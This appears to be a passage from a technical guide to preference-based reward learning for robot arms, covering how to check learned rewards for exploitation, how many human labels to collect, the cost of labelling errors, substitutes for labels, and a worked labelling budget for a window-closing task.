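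Plotting the reward over time also helps, because the total can be right even when the model keeps giving high scores after the robot has dropped the object. If all the scores cluster in the middle of the range, as the fitted rewards did in Yang and colleagues' walker tests, they give the policy little guidance.

This check covers only the kinds of failure someone thought to include. It also needs at least one success, which may not exist early in online training. And it can't show whether the reward model has learned a style preference, such as closing the window gently.

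To help check the reward model, a program can list the 20 highest-scoring stored clips and the current policy's highest-scoring attempts, which a person can watch in a minute or two. If any show useless behaviour, the reward model is scoring it too highly, and the policy has already learned that behaviour or probably will. To correct the error, a person can compare that clip with an ordinary good one in the next labelling session. Few labels are more useful, because this one lowers the score of behaviour the policy is moving toward.

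During training, people should also periodically judge a few attempts and compare their judgments with the learned reward. If the learned reward keeps rising but the share of successful attempts doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model. Rescoring attempts after each refit complicates the comparison because the reward's scale can change, so the comparison should use one version of the reward model throughout.

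Watching the policy can't reveal behaviour it has yet to discover, so the check has to be repeated during training. Watching also misses anything the camera doesn't show, such as contact forces or whether the gripper is holding an object or only blocking the view of it. A second camera angle would have exposed the false grasp.

The final test is to run the finished policy on the robot from new starting positions and have a person, or a sensor that played no part in the reward, judge whether each attempt succeeded. Success in simulation isn't a reliable substitute for this test. In Ni and colleagues' trials on the UR5 arm, QPA's policy opened the door in every simulated attempt but in only 30% of the real ones, and RUNE's success rate fell from 100% to 40%. Even SENIOR's policy, which did best on the real arm, fell from 100% to 60% at closing a box.

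Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds in 17 of them, its true success rate is probably between 64% and 95%. Even a policy that succeeds in all 20 could still fail once in every seven or eight attempts. Guarding against rare but dangerous failures takes far more trials, or a separate safety limit on the robot.

A failed trial also doesn't show why the robot failed. To find out, one can score the failed attempts with the reward model, if the model can take the real robot's measurements as input. If a failed attempt gets a high score, the reward is wrong, and the next labels should go to similar clips. If it gets a low score, the reward model rated it correctly, and further training or a better simulation is more likely to help than more human labels.

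## Deciding how many labels to collect

A team has to plan its labelling before it knows how fast the robot will learn. Published label counts for robot-arm tasks range from five to 50,000, which makes them hard to plan from. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each robot started with.

### Performance against the number of labels

Luu and colleagues varied the number of labels from 5 to 1,000 in their offline tests. Their baseline, which fits a reward model to only the labelled pairs, needed roughly 50 to 100 labels on the locomotion datasets and about 1,000 on Meta-World to match a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. They also trained the baseline with scripted labels for all the extra pairs that VOTP would label by inference, so their results cover much larger numbers of labels too.

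| Labels | Locomotion score | Meta-World success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 50 to 100 | Matches ground-truth reward | Below it |
| About 1,000 | – | Matches ground-truth reward |
| 10,000 (locomotion) or 50,000 (Meta-World) | 92.4 | 73% |
| Ground-truth reward, no labels | 93.6 | 71.0% |

(Luu and colleagues print 80.1% for the 50,000 labels, but their scores for the four tasks average 73%.)

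On Meta-World, increasing the number of labels from about 1,000 to 50,000 improved performance by roughly two percentage points. The remaining failures probably come from the recorded data or the training algorithm, which more labels can't fix. Inferred labels reduce the number of human labels needed to reach a given level of performance. VOTP matched the ground-truth reward with fewer labels than the baselines on every dataset except one of the walker datasets.

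For online learning, the clearest comparison comes from Hejna and Sadigh's cheetah task, with a target speed of 1.5 metres per second. PEBBLE performed far worse with 1,000 scripted labels than their pre-trained method did with about 100. But the pre-training had used 400,000 scripted labels, 40,000 for each of ten other target speeds. Those speeds included 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second, so the method needed the new labels for little more than identifying a target between two speeds it had already trained on.

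The timing of the labels also matters. When Cao and colleagues held PEBBLE's sessions every 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000, its success rate fell below 60%, even though it still received 1,250 labels. The rate also fell below 60% with only 500 labels in small, frequent sessions, so the extra 750 labels had no obvious benefit when the sessions were few and widely spaced.

A curve can also look flat because the behaviour in the queries stays the same. Yang and colleagues lost only about 10% of performance when they went from 2,000 labels to 200, but they built the 2,000 pairs from just 400 segments, so each segment appeared in ten pairs on average. If the 200 pairs came from the same segments, they could still have included every segment once, and a random choice would have left out only about 37% of them. The cut would then have removed mostly repeat appearances of the same segments.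 Someone who cuts the number of labels tenfold by recording a tenth as many clips should expect a larger loss.

### Why offline and online counts are not comparable

A robot trained offline learns from recordings that often include successful attempts, and the training algorithm tends to keep the robot's behavior close to what was recorded. Luu and colleagues tested how much this helps by training policies on deliberately wrong rewards.

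| Reward at each step | Locomotion score | Meta-World success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 93.6 | 71.0% |
| Zero | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| Random number | 58.3 | 48.7% |
| Ground truth with the sign reversed | 9.6 | 34.2% |

A policy trained to do the opposite of the Meta-World tasks still completed them a third of the time. The plain baseline with ten labels did no better, at 31.0%. The 1,000 labels are therefore what it took to raise success from 51% to 71%, whereas an online robot starts from nothing and researchers usually want it to get close to 100%.

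Labels collected online also have to cover behaviour that changes during training. The length of the labelled segments differs between studies too. Luu and colleagues' simulated segments were 64 or 100 steps long, and Hejna and Sadigh's arm segments were 25.

Before collecting any labels, anyone planning an offline project can train a policy with a reward of zero. If that policy already succeeds half the time, a published result achieved with ten labels is weaker evidence of the labels' value than it seems, because much of the success may not depend on them.

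### More labels with a linear reward

There is a clean mathematical answer when the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the usual Bradley-Terry fit converges to the true reward in this case. With n labels, the error falls roughly as

$$\text{error} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

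where C is a constant that depends on the data. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and a reward with twice as many features needs twice as many labels for the same error.

The rate holds only if the labelled pairs have good coverage, meaning that the clips in a pair differ enough in every feature that matters. If the clips in each pair differ by Δ in a single feature, such as gripper speed, and the person is nearly undecided between them, the standard error of that feature's weight after n labels is about 2/(Δ√n). With Δ = 1 and 100 labels, the error is 0.2. With Δ = 0.1, it is 2.0, and reducing it to 0.2 would take 10,000 labels. If the gripper moves at nearly the same speed in every window-closing clip, 100 labels leave the value of speed almost unknown, even if they give a good estimate of the value of closing the window.

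Training a policy makes poor coverage more harmful because it favours whatever behaviour scores highest, even if that score depends on a badly measured weight. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy trained on the ordinary fit can fail even though the fit itself converges. They get better policies with a pessimistic method, which scores behaviour using the least favourable reward that still fits the labels reasonably well. This method also needs good coverage, because it gives a low score to good behaviour that the labels don't cover.

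People can also rank several clips at once. A reward model fitted to the pairs in each ranking still converges, but with plenty of data, fitting each ranking as a whole uses the labels more efficiently.

None of this gives a label count for a neural reward model. The formula needs a fixed list of features, but a network learns its features from the same labels that set their weights. Using the number of network weights as d makes the problem look much harder than it is. With d = 65,536 and 100 labels, the square root is about 26, compared with 0.3 for ten features, yet networks of that size have learned tasks from 100 labels after pre-training. Pre-training evidently leaves far fewer quantities to learn from the labels, but nobody knows how to count them. Coverage is also harder to judge, because the labelled pairs may not constrain how a network scores even a slightly unfamiliar clip.

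It still seems reasonable to expect diminishing returns, and to measure them by checking the robot each time the number of labels doubles, for example after 40, 80 and 160 labels. If the square-root rule holds, the error would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

### The price of wrong answers

Suppose a person means to choose clip 1 with probability p, and a slip reverses the recorded answer with probability e. The recorded share p′ then satisfies

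$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the person would choose clip 1 in 70% of cases, but each label has a chance e of being flipped, clip 1 gets on average 60% of the labels when e is 25% and 54% when e is 40%. The flips multiply its lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, while the random scatter in an average of n labels stays at about 1/(2√n). Reducing the scatter in proportion to the lead takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

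This factor is right for pairs where the person is nearly undecided. Slips do more harm on clear pairs, where a careful person's answers would vary little. The last column below is for pairs where the person means to choose the better clip 90% of the time.

| Reversed labels | Labels needed, close pairs | Labels needed, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
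| 15% | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 9.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 68 times |

A theoretical bound from outside robotics supports the middle column. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) requires 1 − 2e to be at least a constant times √(log N/N), where N is the number of labels. Ignoring the logarithm, the required N therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor as in that column.

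The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, and that the fitting procedure allows for them. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which studies language models trained directly on preferences, also assumes that the slip rate is known. In practice, it suggests choosing the rate by cross-validation, which means fitting the model with several assumed rates and keeping the rate whose model best predicts the labels left out of the fit. A hundred labels are probably too few to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20% this way. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as a camera angle that hides the handle, collecting more labels won't average them out.

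The policy's success rate can also fall more abruptly than the formula suggests. Cao and colleagues trained an arm to press a button with some of the scripted labels reversed. With a hand-written prior reward, the arm succeeded in 98.8% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong and 46.0% when 15% were. Without a prior, the figures were 16.0% and 2.3%. By the formula, going from 10% to 15% should require only 31% more labels. A modest increase in the reward's error can apparently stop the policy from learning the task, so planning for exactly the number of labels the formula gives is risky.

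Going by the middle column, hurrying rarely saves time. If a labeller cuts the time per answer from ten seconds to six and the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the same progress takes 1.8 times as many labels and slightly more time overall. Asking every query three times and taking the majority answer is also inefficient. It lowers an error rate of 25% to about 16%, which reduces the factor from 4 to 2.1, but needing three answers per label raises it to 6.3. New queries are a better use of a person's time, and repeats are mainly useful for estimating the error rate e.

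### What replaces the missing labels

Methods that need few human labels get their information from somewhere else. The table lists what each one used.

| Method | Labels or choices for the new task | What it used in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a window | 64 from a person | 1.5 million scripted comparisons from ten earlier tasks |
| Luu and colleagues, real arm | 5 or 10 from a person | 40 or 50 recorded attempts, 2,000 or 3,000 unlabelled pairs and a pre-trained video model |
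| Yang and colleagues, walking and running | 200 to 2,000 from a program | 5 million steps of reward-free experience for each robot |
| Cao and colleagues, opening a window | 400 from people | A hand-written distance reward |
| Chen and colleagues, three humanoid tasks | 100 from a person | GPT-5.5's scores, written milestones and two hours of demonstrations per task |
| Yu and colleagues, simulated tasks | 49 choices between videos | Reward programs by GPT-4, the simulator's code and 30 training runs |
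| Liang and colleagues, real arm | None | More than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot |

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained their reward model on about 23,000 scripted comparisons for every human label they used in the window task. They reused the same pre-trained model for six new tasks, so this ratio overstates how much scripted data each task required.

In other cases, the substitute itself takes human work. For Luu and colleagues' banana task, somebody steered 40 attempts by keyboard. If each took 30 seconds, including putting the banana back, recording them took 20 minutes. Five labels at ten seconds each would take under a minute, less than a twentieth of the total human time.

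A rough reward is the easiest substitute to write, often a single line, but the robot must be able to measure every quantity in it. For the tests on a real arm, Cao and colleagues fixed a printed marker to the cube and tracked it with cameras. Labels were still needed with a rough reward. On unlocking a door and pressing a button, policies trained on the rough reward alone reached at most 60% success, and adding preference labels raised this to 100%.

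It usually makes sense to use whichever substitute for labels the team already has. A laboratory with old recordings gets unlabelled video for free, but for one with a new robot and no recordings, collecting millions of steps could easily cost more than asking another thousand preference questions.

### Preferences against other feedback

Instead of comparisons, the same person could spend the time on other input, such as success examples, which are states in which the task is already done. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method, using 200 scripted preferences, with Recursive Classification of Examples, a method by Benjamin Eysenbach, Sergey Levine and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, using 200 success examples.

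On the cheetah task, learning from an expert policy's examples was slower and reached a lower final result than learning from preferences. Hejna and Sadigh also made examples without an expert by taking random states and changing the recorded speed to the target. Performance then collapsed because nobody had specified the joint positions for running at that speed. On a second task, a point had to get past a barrier to reach a goal. The example-based method never overcame the difficulty of finding the way, while the preference-based method almost matched training on the true reward.

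The test was unfair even though the numbers of preferences and examples were equal. The preference method had been pre-trained on hundreds of thousands of scripted comparisons, and the other method had no such pre-training. On the barrier task, the scripted teacher's reward function also rewarded the point for approaching the crossing place first and then the goal, so the preferences described the route, while the examples showed only the destination. A person could also describe a route through preferences, which is an advantage of comparisons, but the test doesn't measure how large that advantage is per minute of human effort. The two kinds of feedback also take different amounts of work, and Hejna and Sadigh think examples may be harder to collect.

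Success labels are quicker to give than preferences because the person watches one attempt instead of two. Labeling 20 attempts, ten of them successful, takes 20 viewings and implies 100 comparisons of a success with a failure, whereas 20 viewings yield only ten answers to separate preference queries. For a task with a clear finish and a robot that succeeds about half the time, success labels seem the better choice. But they are nearly useless at the start of training. If the robot succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts include no success, in which case a gripper that nearly had the handle gets the same label as one that never moved. Success labels also provide no way to rank two successes by how gently the window closed.

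A demonstration provides much more information per minute than preference labels, as long as somebody can perform the task with the robot's body. Thirty seconds of guiding an arm yields hundreds of actions in the right order, while three preference answers in the same time yield about three bits. Preferences can then improve on what the person showed. Mehta and Losey found in simulations that combining demonstrations, preferences and corrections worked best, but they counted inputs rather than minutes, so the best way to divide an hour among the three is still unknown.

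Numerical rewards for single steps are the most detailed feedback. Yang and colleagues compared their 2,000 scripted preferences with methods that received the true reward for 10,000 steps, though a person could hardly give that many consistent numbers. Their method scored higher on the four-legged robot (826 against 619 for the best rival) and lower in the maze (501 against 671), with small differences on the other two robots. It also fine-tuned its networks for each task, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

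### Seconds per answer

Few studies report how long people take, and those that do measured different things.

| Source | Seconds per query | Time for 100 queries | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, contractors | 3 to 5 | 5 to 8 minutes | 0.8 to 1.4 hours |
| Hejna and Sadigh, one expert | 9 to 11 | 15 to 18 minutes | 2.4 to 2.9 hours |
| *FARPLS*, average participant | 26 | 43 minutes | 7 hours |

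The contractors judged clips of one to two seconds. The expert's figures are total session time, including waits, divided by the number of queries for all four policies. With a single policy, waiting would take up a larger share of the session.

In the preliminary study for *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot trajectories, participants each compared 36 pairs using a basic interface modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues. They took 15.4 minutes on average, ranging from 6 minutes (10 seconds per pair) to 22 minutes (37 seconds per pair). Longer recordings probably explain part of the difference from the contractors. A team should time its own labellers on its own clips before committing to a finishing date.

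### A budget for one task

Suppose a team is training a robot arm to close a window, using simulation and a reward model pre-trained on similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's method did well on this task with 100 scripted labels. If people reverse 10% of their answers, the team can multiply by the factor of 1.6 to get about 160 labels. That leaves some margin, since 64 labels from Hejna and Sadigh's expert were enough for progress.

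The table assumes that people skip a tenth of the new queries and take ten seconds over each one.

| Part of the budget | Answers | Queries shown | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, also used for training | 20 | 22 | 4 |
| Main batch | 140 | 156 | 26 |
| Repeated queries | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Held-out labels | 50 | 56 | 9 |
| Total | 230 | 254 | 42 |

At the 26 seconds per query measured for *FARPLS*, the total is about an hour and 50 minutes. Writing the instructions, watching the highest-scoring clips and judging 20 final attempts on the real arm might take another hour. The whole job would then take 1.75 to 3 hours of human work, not counting any waiting.

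The pilot helps the team catch bad questions before collecting most of the labels. If people skip a third of the pairs or take 40 seconds over each, the team should change the camera angle or clip length before continuing. It should then collect the main batch in small sessions spread over training, reserving the last 20 or so labels for the nearly finished policy's behavior.

The program repeats 20 earlier queries with the left and right clips swapped. If slips are independent and happen with probability e, two answers to the same query differ with probability 2e(1 − e). That is 18% for e = 10%, or about four disagreements in 20 repeats, and 38% for e = 25%, or seven or eight. Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate, since four disagreements are compatible with any error rate from about 4% to 30%, but eight or more are a good reason to stop and find out what is confusing people. Repeats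 can't reveal a mistake that the same person makes every time.

The error rate also affects how to interpret the model's agreement with the 50 held-out labels. If 10% of the labels are mistakes, a perfect reward model would agree with only 90% of them. If the error rate is e and the model agrees with a share A of the labels, it matches what the person meant about (A − e)/(1 − 2e) of the time. With a 10% error rate, agreement of 80% corresponds to an accuracy of 87.5%.

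Without the pre-trained model, PEBBLE matched the pre-trained method on the same task with 4,000 scripted labels. Allowing for 10% errors and 10% skips, a person would need to go through about 6,900 queries, which would take 19 hours at ten seconds each. Few people would agree to do this for one task, so a team without a pre-trained model should spend its first day on a rough reward or a handful of demonstrations.

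The team should treat the label budget as a plan to revise at 40, 80 and 160 labels. Fifty held-out answers are too few to reliably show an improvement of a few percentage points, so the team should also check how often the robot closes the window. If neither measure has changed between 80 and 160 labels, another 160 of the same kind will probably help little. The team would do better to spend the next half-hour finding clips of behaviour that nobody has judged.
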